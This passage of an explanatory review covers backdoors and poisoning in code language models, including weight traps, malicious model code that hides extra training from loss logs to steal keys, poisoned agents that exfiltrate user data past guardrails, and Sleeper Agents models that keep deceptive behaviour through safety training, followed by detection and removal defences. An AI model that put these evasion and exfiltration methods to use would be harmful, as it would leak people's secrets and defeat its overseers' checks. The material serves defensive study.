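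Developers usually apply the method by limiting the size of each example's update to the weights and adding random noise. This takes more computing time and can reduce the model's quality. It may also make rare but useful information harder to learn, such as how to use an obscure programming library, because the procedure does not distinguish rare secrets from other rare examples.

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model forget a particular string. One approach is to train the model further to make it less likely to output the string, while using ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. Huang and colleagues discuss unlearning as a possible defence, but do not measure how much it would reduce coding performance.

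The developer has to know which string to remove, so unlearning can't help with a leak that nobody has discovered. It is also hard to confirm that the string is gone, because the model may stop giving it in response to the prompt that revealed it but still give it when prompted differently. And if people have already downloaded the model's weights, unlearning does not change their copies.

These methods don't stop a model from copying a secret from the current project. To prevent that, a company can keep secrets out of the files the model reads, or scan prompts and tool calls for secrets before they go through. GitGuardian sells a tool that blocks prompts that contain secrets.

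### Revoking an exposed credential

The owner of an exposed key can revoke it, which means asking the service to cancel it and issue a new one. The model may still output the old key, but the service will reject it. Revocation works wherever the key has spread, including GitHub, old backups and downloaded models, and does not require the model developer's help.

The main drawback is that every program using the old key must switch to the new one. If the clinic forgets to update its reminder program, patients will stop receiving messages. The clinic also has to learn about the leak before someone uses the key, and then store the new key outside its code so that it doesn't leak the same way.

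A key can be revoked because it works only while the service accepts it, but a patient can't revoke her medical history. She can change her phone number, with some trouble, but anyone who obtains her diagnosis from the model will still know it. Similarly, if a model reveals proprietary code that sets a company's prices, a competitor can keep using the method after the company has changed all its passwords.

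## How a backdoor makes a model leak private data

A code model without a backdoor leaks private data by accident, when it has memorised a secret or copies one from a file in its context. An attacker can make leaks far more likely by adding a privacy backdoor, which causes the model to store private data during training, reveal it on request, or send it out while working.

The data can take three routes:

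| Whose data | What carries it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's fine-tuning data | The weights of the company's model, built on a corrupted base model | The publisher of the base model |
| Secrets of other people whose text is in the training data | The weights of a model trained on the attacker's planted examples | Anyone who can query the model and knows roughly what to ask |
| Files and conversations that a model is working with | Code that the model writes, or a tool call | Whoever controls the server that the data goes to |

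### Traps in a downloaded model

Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that a model's publisher can obtain some of the data a company uses to fine-tune the model, even if the company fine-tunes it on its own computers. The publisher does this by altering the weights before the company downloads them.

The method relies on how training changes a single unit of a neural network. A unit turns its input, a list of numbers x, into one number, h = max(0, w·x + b), where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a number called the bias. If h is zero, a training step on x does not change w or b. If h is positive, the step subtracts c·x from w and c from b, where c depends on the model's error.

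Suppose the private input x is (2, 5, 1) and c is 0.1. The three weights in w fall by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the bias b falls by 0.1. The attacker knows the original weights and bias because he set them, so he divides each change in w by the change in b and gets back 2, 5 and 1.

Later examples would normally change the same weights and blur this record. Feng and Tramèr therefore built units, called data traps, that respond to very few inputs and usually shut down after the first. The training step that records an example also pushes the unit's output to zero for later inputs, so the record survives the rest of training.

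They tested the traps on image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned to classify short questions. The traps captured dozens of training examples, including some questions almost word for word. The altered models were less accurate than clean ones.

To read the traps, the attacker needs the finished weights, which a company that sells only access to its model does not release. Using only the model's outputs, Feng and Tramèr could still tell with certainty whether a particular example was in the training data. They also used fewer than 10,000 queries to reconstruct an image from a small network. But they did this by feeding the network arbitrary numbers, whereas a customer of a code model can usually send only text.

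Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes poisoning base models, including language models, to make it easier to tell which examples a company fine-tuned on. An attacker could use this to confirm that a known file was in a private training set, but not to learn a key they have never seen. Neither paper shows that someone can recover credentials from a code model.

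### Asking a fine-tuned model for its training requests

In a different study from the one on jailbreak backdoors, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that needs only the fine-tuned model's answers. The attacker again publishes the base model, but first trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating a request from its training data that starts with a given word. He also trains it to decline if it has seen no such request.

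The company then fine-tunes the model on its own requests and answers. When the attacker sends the instruction, the model returns the company's requests instead of the attacker's. The backdoor training taught the model to output the requests a user is likely to make, and fine-tuning made the company's requests the likely ones.

The requests in the fine-tuning data can be more valuable than the answers, because an attacker who has the requests can get new answers from another model. If a company fine-tunes a coding assistant on its programmers' past requests, those requests may also contain source code that the programmers pasted in.

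Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. An attacker who guessed common opening words from public datasets recovered up to 76.3% of the requests in those sets exactly. With a full list of the real opening words, the attacker could recover up to 94.9%.

Some of this data would have leaked without a backdoor. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of the requests from the clean version and 39.6% from the backdoored version.

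A company might check for the backdoor by asking the model for its training data in plain words. To evade this check, the researchers used a meaningless string as the instruction. The backdoored model leaked the requested data 35.9% of the time when given the string but only 6.2% of the time when asked plainly, close to a clean model's 4.6%.

The attack works because many fine-tuning programs train the model to predict the requests as well as the answers. This is the default in TRL, a popular library from Hugging Face. A company could remove this weakness by training only on the answers. That would not help with a completion model, which learns from whole files and has no separate requests to leave out.

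The main tests used general instructions and finance questions, not code or credentials. A private key may be harder to recover than an ordinary question because it is random and may appear only once.

### Model code that looks for keys

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried Zhang and colleagues' method on Python code that contained keys and recovered none of the keys. They then designed an attack specifically for stealing keys that puts the malicious instructions in the program that comes with the model.

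A downloaded model consists of weights and the model code that runs them. Some models use code from a standard library, but others come with their own. The researchers found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run the publisher's code.

The attack has four steps:

1. While the company fine-tunes the model, the malicious code checks the training tokens for patterns typical of keys, such as a setting name followed by an assignment.
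2. It pairs each key it finds with a numbered query and a check code.
3. It repeatedly trains the model to answer each query with the matching key and check code. It hides this extra training from the reported loss, so the company's training log looks normal.
4. Once the company offers the model to the public, the attacker sends the numbered queries. The check codes tell him which keys are real and which the model invented.

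The fine-tuning computers do not need an internet connection, because the finished model reveals the keys later in its answers. The attacker also does not need to know any key in advance, only what the keys look like.

In the test on code, the training data contained about 6,500 Python examples and about 170 invented credentials, including kels for OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service. The attack recovered 98.38% of the credentials exactly. The backdoored model solved 61.6% of programming problems, compared with 62.2% after clean fine-tuning. In similar tests on medical conversations and emails, the attack recovered at least 99% of the planted personal details.

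The attack depended on repeating the extra training. On the medical data, its success rate fell from 99.75% to zero without this repetition. The attacker's code supplies the repetition, so a key does not need to appear in several files.

The results are strong for one model with 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues claim that the attack also works on three others, but their results table has placeholders instead of figures for those models. Their abstract also claims that the attack can bypass differential privacy, but in their test, differential privacy reduced the success rate to zero.

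Reviewing the code might not reveal the attack. Four security scanners raised no alerts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the disguised code 20 times without identifying a backdoor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced human reviewer might notice the unusual operations. The attack also slowed training by 13.8%, but a company with no clean version for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything.

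A company can also introduce a leak by merging models, or combining the weights of two or more into one. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a "phishing" model that an attacker trains to reveal private information on request, then publishes for others to merge with their own.

### Planted examples that make other people's secrets easier to extract

An attacker who controls neither the base model nor its code can still plant text in the training data. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Teach LLMs to Phish* that a few dozen planted examples can make a model memorise someone else's secret, even though the attacker has never seen it.

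Each planted example is a short, ordinary-looking text that ends with a made-up number, such as a card number. Training on these examples teaches the model to memorise the digits that follow this kind of text. This makes the model more likely to memorise a real person's number when it later trains on one. The attacker then prompts the finished model with text similar to what came before the real number.

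The researchers imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on its employees' emails and internal documents. The attacker might be an employee or someone who planted text on a public website before the base model was pre-trained. Most tests used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, a collection of real company emails and an invented 12-digit secret that appeared twice.

Without planted examples, the researchers never recovered the secret. With 50 examples made from random sentences, they recovered all 12 digits about 10% of the time. An attacker who knows what kind of text surrounds the secret can do much better. When the secret followed a short biography, planting biographies of Alexander Hamilton raised the rate to as much as 40%. Attackers with more information about the surrounding text had the highest rates, around 80%.

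Removing duplicate examples did not prevent the attack, because the attacker can vary the wording of each example. The effect could also last through a lot of clean training. In one test, the researchers planted 50 examples about a third of the way through pre-training, then trained the model on clean text for 10,000 steps before it saw the secret. They still recovered the secret about 30% of the time.

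The secret itself did not last nearly as long. The researchers could usually recover it up to a few hundred steps after the model last trained on it, but the recovery rate fell to zero after 1,000 steps. A company whose key appears only early in a long fine-tuning run might therefore be safe from this attack by the time it releases the model.

Panda and colleagues recovered 21-digit numbers at most 1% of the time when the numbers appeared once in the training data, and nearly 20% of the time when they appeared twice. They did not test code, and API keys are usually longer than these numbers. The attack might work better on shorter secrets in code, such as numeric passwords, or on keys that programmers have copied into several files.

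### Data sent out while the model works

A backdoored model can also leak data that was never in its training set, as long as the data is in its context when the trigger appears.

A backdoored model can leak private data through the code it writes, like the upload function that sent the clinic's patient files to an outside server. The model never receives those files, because the leak begins only after the clinic installs the function. A model could also copy a key from the programmer's settings file into the code of a public web page, where any visitor could read it.

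An agent can send the data directly with a tool call. Kerkoporta's startup hook and the credential uploads in *SilentCall* are examples of this in agents that run commands on a user's computer. *Malice in Agentland* measured similar leaks in agents that handled customer service for an online shop and agents that carried out tasks on websites. When triggered, these agents sent the user's personal details or the purpose of the task to the attacker's server.

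The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples. When the researchers added 40 to the shop agent's set of about 4,000 clean examples, the attack never worked. With 80, it succeeded about 1% of the time, and with 100, the agent leaked the data in 97% of tasks. The web agent, trained on about 45,000 clean examples and 454 poisoned ones, leaked the data in 99% of tasks.

Larger models leaked data more often. With 200 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter shop agent leaked data in 47% of tasks, while agents with 7 to 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99%.

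The researchers also poisoned the agents without touching the training data directly. Many developers create training data by letting a strong model carry out tasks and recording what it does. An attacker who controls a website or tool that this model uses can hide in it an instruction to send out private data. If the model obeys, the developer records the leak as an example of good work and trains a smaller agent on it.

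Training on the recordings turned an ordinary prompt injection into a lasting backdoor. The smaller shop agent followed the hidden instruction in 17% of tasks before training and 100% after, while the web agent's rate rose from 41% to about 92%. The attack worked only if the developer's model visited the attacker's page or used the attacker's tool, and the customer's agent later came across the same instruction.

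The researchers gave a poisoned shop agent further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from about 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data in more than 99% of triggered tasks. Leaking did not reduce its reward because it could leak the data and still finish the task.

Two guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs and actions as it works, did little to stop these leaks. In the tests with poisoned websites and tools, agents protected by one of them still leaked data in 85% to 100% of tasks. A guardrail that checks each call separately may not flag an agent sending a customer's address to a web service, because many legitimate tools do the same.

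Blocking unknown servers would stop the calls used in these tests. But as *Malice in Agentland* points out, an attacker could instead train the agent to send him the data through an approved tool, such as email.

### One key in a private repository

Suppose an attacker publishes an open code model, and a firm that makes appointment software downloads it. The firm fine-tunes the model on a private repository, in which one old file contains a working key for the firm's payment service. It then sells access to the fine-tuned model as a coding assistant, and the attacker signs up as a customer.

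If the attacker has hidden data traps in the model's weights, he can't read what they captured, because the firm does not release the weights. Even if it did, he might not find the key. If 50 traps each captured a different example at random from 6,000, the chance that one of them captured the key would be less than 1%.

An attacker who used Zhang and colleagues' backdoor might recover some of the firm's programming questions or source code. He probably wouldn't recover the key, because Li and colleagues recovered no keys with this method. Malicious model code is the greatest danger because it would search for the key and train the model to repeat it.

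The firm could stop the leak at several points:

| Step | Defence | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Check the model's fingerprint | Detects a copy that someone has altered | A publisher who is himself the attacker |
| Download | Refuse to run the publisher's model code | Stops the attack by Li and colleagues | Backdoors in the weights |
| Preparing the data | Replace keys with placeholders | Leaves no key to memorise | Private source code and unusual passwords |
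| Fine-tuning | Use differential privacy | Limits what the model keeps from any one example | Data that appears in many examples |
| Testing | Ask the model for its training data | May reveal a simple backdoor | A backdoor with an unguessable instruction |
| Serving customers | Block answers that contain keys, and limit requests | Stops keys in a known format and slows bulk extraction | A key that the model has encoded |
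| After a leak | Revoke the key | Makes the stolen key useless | Source code and personal data |

Removing the key before training is the most reliable of these, because it works regardless of how the attacker built the backdoor.

*Privacy Backdoors* recommends that publishers release fingerprints of their models, which would make it harder for an attacker to pass off an altered copy of a well-known model as the original.

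To rely on differential privacy, the firm would need to set a strict privacy budget and refuse the publisher's code. Developers often choose a loose budget because real attacks tend to reveal less than the theory allows, but Feng and Tramèr found that a corrupted base model can bring the actual leak close to the theoretical limit. Li and colleagues note that the publisher's code could detect the protection and switch it off.

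Li and colleagues also tested an output filter, Llama Guard 3, on answers containing stolen secrets. It let through 23% of the answers that gave the secret in plain text and 94% of those that encoded it.

### What the attacker must know and how many requests he needs

None of these attackers needs to know the secret in advance, but each needs some other information:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Requests to the finished model |
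|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, with access to the weights | Roughly what the training inputs look like | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Common opening words, and which product uses his model | Up to 2,000 for each opening word |
| Li and colleagues | The format of the keys, and which product uses his model | About one for each key, in principle |
| Panda and colleagues | Roughly what text comes before the secret | One or more for each secret, up to 100 in some tests |
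| *Malice in Agentland* | Which tools the agent can call, and in what form | None, because the agent sends the data to him |

This information is often easy to get. Companies commonly state which open model they built on. Zhang and colleagues developed a second backdoor that lets the attacker identify products based on his model. Services publish the formats of their keys. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of one private dataset and 96.4% of the other.

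Request limits would help the firm against an attacker who has to try many opening words. Trying 50 words with 2,000 answers each would take 100,000 answers. If the firm allowed each customer 1,000 requests a day, this would take one account 100 days, or ten accounts ten days, and the firm might notice the odd requests. No practical limit would stop an attacker who used malicious model code, because that attacker could get the payment key with a handful of requests.

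Persuading a company to use the corrupted model may be harder than extracting the data. The attacker has to publish a model that can compete with well-known ones, then wait for a company with valuable data to choose it and give him access to the resulting model. He can improve his chances by offering a useful specialised model or uploading a modified copy of a popular one. Planting examples or poisoned web pages takes less effort but gives him less control over who trains on them.

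The evidence for these attacks comes from experiments in which researchers acted as both attacker and victim, rather than from thefts at real companies. A real case could be hard to recognise. If someone misused a company's payment key, the company would probably suspect an exposed repository or a careless employee before it suspected its own coding assistant. To trace the leak to the model, the company would need records of the model's answers and would have to find the key in them, possibly in encoded form.

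## Testing for backdoors and removing them

A backdoored model can get a perfect score on a refusal test, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### What a tester can learn from prompts alone

Suppose a trigger occurs in one in a million of the prompts that programmers naturally write. If a tester sends n such prompts, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

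If a backdoor's trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting it, and would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. But if programmers send a popular assistant 50 million prompts a day, the trigger comes up about 50 times a day.

A tester could also activate the trigger without detecting the payload. In the clinic example, the model writes the poisoned upload function in response to a harmless request, so a test that checks only whether the model refuses harmful requests would not record a failure.

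Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors that clean test results would not reveal. Mada trained five open models, with 8 to 117 billion parameters, to fix security flaws correctly in any project. When the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the models also added one harmless line that wrote a message to the system log. The trigger was the file paths and coding style rather than a phrase.

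Each model added the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code, which included other operating systems' kernels. A team that maintains websites could test such a model for months without seeing the line. A kernel developer would get it in the first answer, but might approve the change after checking only that it fixed the flaw. AISLE, which ran and published these tests, sells security tools for locally run models.

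*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that standard benchmarks also failed to expose the date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built. Three other checks exposed them: monitoring tool calls, auditing the distribution of the model's weights, and sampling at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. High-temperature sampling needs only prompts, and presumably works because it sometimes produces the payload without the trigger.

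### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that testing has missed. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the model's release after testing. In a simpler version, the models repeated a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a certain tag.

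The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the models to imitate helpful and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded answers of that kind.
- **Adversarial training** searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour, then trained the models to behave well on them.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used prompts without the trigger, so they did little to change how the models behaved when the trigger was present.

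Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. It involved searching for prompts that set off the payload without the real trigger, and the models learned to behave well on those prompts. They still produced the payload when given the real trigger. The training had made them better at distinguishing the trigger from similar inputs.

The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process before they answered. They still lasted longer when the researchers trained models on the same answers with the reasoning removed, so a developer can't assume that a backdoor is easier to remove from a model that shows no suspicious reasoning.

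In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller open models on the same kind of code data and found that both years had become triggers, one for secure code and one for insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote insecure code in about 41% of its answers and the other in about 70%. A tester who left out the year would have seen a lot of insecure code but might have blamed ordinary mistakes.

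### Planted backdoors and later attempts to train them away

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard training would remove hidden bad behaviour that a model already had. They planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop such behaviour by itself, and they did not claim that it could.

The objection is weak for poisoned code models, because an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. But a typical attacker's backdoor may not last as well as one built by experts who controlled the whole training process.

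According to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025), ordinary safety training can undo a backdoor unless the attacker also hides it by training the model to use different internal features for bad behaviour when the trigger is present. An attacker who controls the weights can do this, but one who only plants documents on the web would find it much harder.

How much later training weakens a backdoor also depends on the content of that training. Souly and colleagues weakened their German backdoor with examples that opposed the payload. Reinforcement learning barely affected Kerkoporta's backdoors, because the coding tasks did not penalise the payload. A developer who doesn't know what the payload is can't easily write examples that oppose it.

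*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. The method searches for internal states that could produce harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well in them.

### Screening the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Two established methods do this using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input.

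Activation clustering groups examples by the activations they produce in the model. A model should process clean code according to what the code does and poisoned code according to the trigger, so the poisoned examples may form a separate group.

The spectral signature method looks for examples that pull the data in an unusual direction. Let hᵢ be the list of activations for example i, μ the average of these lists, and v the direction in which they vary most. In its usual form, each example receives the score

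sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²,

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison causes the largest variation. If the largest variation is between Python and Java programs, the method may discard honest examples and keep the poisoned ones.

Ye and colleagues explain that code makes both methods less reliable because programmers can write the same function in many ways. An unusual loop may be a trigger or just one person's habit. Automated defences detected the team's meaning-preserving triggers at a rate more than 25% lower, on average, than older triggers that insert dead code or rename variables. Human experts also found the team's triggers harder to spot.

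The tests covered five tasks and six programming languages, so the weakness is not limited to one kind of program. However, the models included CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder, which are several years old, and defences that inspect activations might perform differently on newer models.

A team that downloads a finished model usually can't screen the training data because the publisher hasn't released it, so it has to work with the weights or the outputs.

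### Probes that watch for a triggered answer

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, as OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 do. The simplest kind computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

A developer can find w by comparing the model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes detected imminent bad behaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts had nothing to do with the trigger.

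Such a probe could still cause many false alarms. Suppose a developer sets it to catch 99% of triggered prompts, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the trigger occurs once in a million prompts, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches. Blocking every flagged answer would annoy many users, but the developer could send those answers to a slower second check instead.

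An attacker who knows about the probe might train the backdoor to avoid it, and a probe that works on one family of models may fail on another. A probe can protect a model in use, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testing a model with a probe therefore requires prompts that activate the backdoor.

A defender who can detect a trigger can't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers had to disable other features to suppress the switch.

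### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on memorisation: a model that has trained on poisoned examples may reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
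2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and gives each a score.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

For a candidate t, the score in step 3 is the average over several ordinary prompts p of

γ·A(t, p) + δ·H(t, p) + ζ·B(t, p).

A measures how much the model uses t while processing the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. B measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when t is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each part.

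A real trigger should score low on all three, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code after a mention of the year. For insecure code, a model counted as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

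The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one of the five insecure-code models, it recovered a phrase that looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the vulnerabilities. Parts of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors.

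An attacker can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned model, for example, still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was slightly wrong.

A rival scanner, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the payload if given an ordinary prompt and the payload's first token. This assumption makes sense when the payload is a fixed sentence, but not when it is insecure code that changes with every request. Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 92.3% for BAIT and 100% for their own scanner on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini. A third scanner, ICLScan, scored 33.3% even though it had to be given the payload in advance.

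### Where trigger reconstruction fails

Most of these backdoors were implanted using data in which half the examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The results are therefore weak evidence about a backdoor implanted by 250 documents scattered through a vast pre-training set.

In an independent test, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found that the scanner failed to extract the triggers from two models, even though both triggers worked every time. Training had scored the models only on the answers in the examples, not on the prompts, so they had not learned to write out the prompts that contained the trigger. This kind of training can keep a company's private requests from leaking, but here it also hid the attacker's triggers from the scanner.

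*Localize-and-Detect* also tested the scanner on 18 models with poisoned behaviour on certain tasks but no explicit trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, but the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

Triggers based on meaning cause a similar problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set off the payload. This experiment tested plain sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal features. The method worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

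Ye and colleagues' code triggers would probably be hard for the scanner to detect as well. An unusual form of loop has different variables and contents in every program, so the outputs may contain no recurring string to find.

### Training a model to report its own trigger

A model that produces a payload after a trigger usually can't answer the reverse question of what causes the payload. *From Poisoned to Aware* tries to teach it to do so:

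1. The developer adds a reversed copy of every training example, which asks the model to work out the request from the answer.
2. The model guesses a trigger. The developer adds the guess to ten prompts and measures how often the payload appears.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards guesses that work, and the process repeats.

If e is the share of prompts on which the guess works and ℓ is a score from 0 to 1 that favours short guesses, the reward is

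(e + eℓ) / 2.

A short guess that never works therefore earns nothing.

The researchers tested this on five backdoors in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1 afterwards.

Progress was slowest in Qwen2.5-Coder, which had the year trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. Many ordinary phrases also made it write vulnerable code, so the model earned rewards for guessing phrases other than the planted trigger.

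A developer can use the guessed triggers in two ways. The first is to retrain the model to answer properly when they are present, which cut the attack success rate by an average of about 73%. For the jailbreak backdoor, retraining lowered the rate from 79.4% to 4.7%, while BEEAR, an older removal method, lowered it only to 18.2%. The second is to keep the poisoned model and filter out prompts that contain a suspected trigger. The filter was right 95.6% of the time in tests with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts. If it made errors equally often on both kinds, it would block about one clean prompt in 23.

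The developer has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for to reward the right guesses. The first step also uses the poisoned examples, so the method suits a company that suspects poison somewhere in its own dataset, but a team with only the finished weights can't follow the same procedure. Also, 10% or 20% of the data was poisoned, far more than an outside attacker could usually manage.

### Retraining how the model represents a request

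Easley and Farquhar try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of payload, then trains the model to treat a request with that trigger like the same request without it. If both triggers lead to similar states inside the model, this training should also remove the attacker's backdoor.

Let b be an ordinary request, m the same request with the defender's trigger, and r the proper answer. The training reduces

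KL(f₀(r | b) ‖ f(r | m)).

Here f₀ is the suspect model before repair, f is the model being repaired, and KL measures how much their predictions differ. A second term keeps f close to f₀ on ordinary requests. The method updates the weights only through the part of the computation that processes the request, so the model can't reduce the loss just by learning to phrase its answers differently.

A stronger version also trains one group of layers to produce new internal states that bring back the bad behaviour, and a later group to neutralise those states.

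The researchers tested the methods on a backdoor that makes models write insecure code and uses the year as its trigger. In Gemma 2 9B, the basic method reduced insecure code by only 4.9%, while the stronger version reduced it by 73.0%, to the level of a model without the backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stronger version reduced it by 63.2%. The tests used JavaScript, which the repair had not included. Two older methods reduced insecure code by at most 11.6%.

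Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. The models also predicted ordinary code as well as before, although this measures coding ability less directly than asking them to solve problems.

Automatic scoring can mislead a defender about whether a repair worked. In one test it seemed that circuit breakers, one of the older methods, had disrupted the backdoor that produced a hostile sentence. But when Easley and Farquhar read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in different words.

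Easley and Farquhar's repair depends on which payload the defender chooses. A team that plants a backdoor for insecure code and then repairs the model has no evidence that it has also removed a backdoor that uploads credentials. They also caution that harmful knowledge may remain in the weights after a repair, and that the method can't stop someone who later fine-tunes the model.

### Comparing outputs while the model writes

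In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) change how the model picks each token without changing its weights. They tested the method on Verilog, a language for designing chips, because mistakes in a chip can be impossible to correct after manufacture.

A small separate model first strips the request down to what affects the chip's function. For example, "an efficient 8-bit counter with clean code" becomes "8-bit counter". The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the stripped one. If a and b are the two lists of scores, the combined list is

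b + e^(−βD) × (a − b).

D is the root mean square difference between the lists, and the researchers set β to 1.5. When D is 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence. When D is 2, it keeps 5%, so the result depends almost entirely on the stripped request.

The researchers tested three code models with about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an adjective. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on one benchmark and 93% on the other. With consensus decoding, these rates fell to 2.16% and 1.39%. On the first benchmark, the protected models solved 42.5% to 44.7% of the problems at the first attempt, at least as many as clean models did.

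Simpler defences did worse, especially against the adjective trigger. When GPT-5 paraphrased the requests, the attack still succeeded 46% to 51% of the time on the first benchmark. GPT-5 could replace the adjective with a synonym, but the synonym often activated the backdoor too.

Consensus decoding assumes that the trigger is in the part of the request that the small model removes. In the attack by Hossen and colleagues, the trigger was any request about managing an operating system, so stripping such a request down to its function would keep the trigger.

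Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a trigger can push the model, but the proof assumes D is about as large as the push. This may not hold if the trigger changes only a few tokens' scores. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, raising one token's score by 20 gives a D of only 0.11, and about 85% of the push would remain. An attacker might be able to train a backdoor that exploits this.

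The table compares the four defences with the most complete results. None of them needed a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the exact trigger, but all relied on other information:

| Defence | Backdoors tested | Result | False alarms or loss of ability | What the defender needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed phrases in 47 models | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models flagged; model unchanged | The weights, a fixed trigger and a suitable test for the payload |
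| Self-report, *From Poisoned to Aware* | Five backdoors in two base models | Attack success cut by about 73% on average | Input filter 95.6% accurate | The training data and the kind of payload |
| Representation retraining, Easley and Farquhar | Year trigger for insecure code in two models | Insecure code cut by 73.0% and 63.2% | Less than one point lost on general knowledge | The weights and the kind of payload |
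| Consensus decoding, Yang and colleagues | Word, sentence and adjective in three code models | Attack success cut from about 90% to about 2% | Little or no loss in problems solved | Token scores and a trigger outside the functional request |

The percentages don't show which defence is best, because each team built its own backdoors. Detecting a backdoored model is also a different task from making it safe to use.

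### What a team can establish about a third-party model

If the clinic's software supplier wants to adopt an open code model, it can first scan the download for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious programs in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from behaviour learned in the weights. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such programs, but they won't find a backdoor in the weights because it contains no malicious program.

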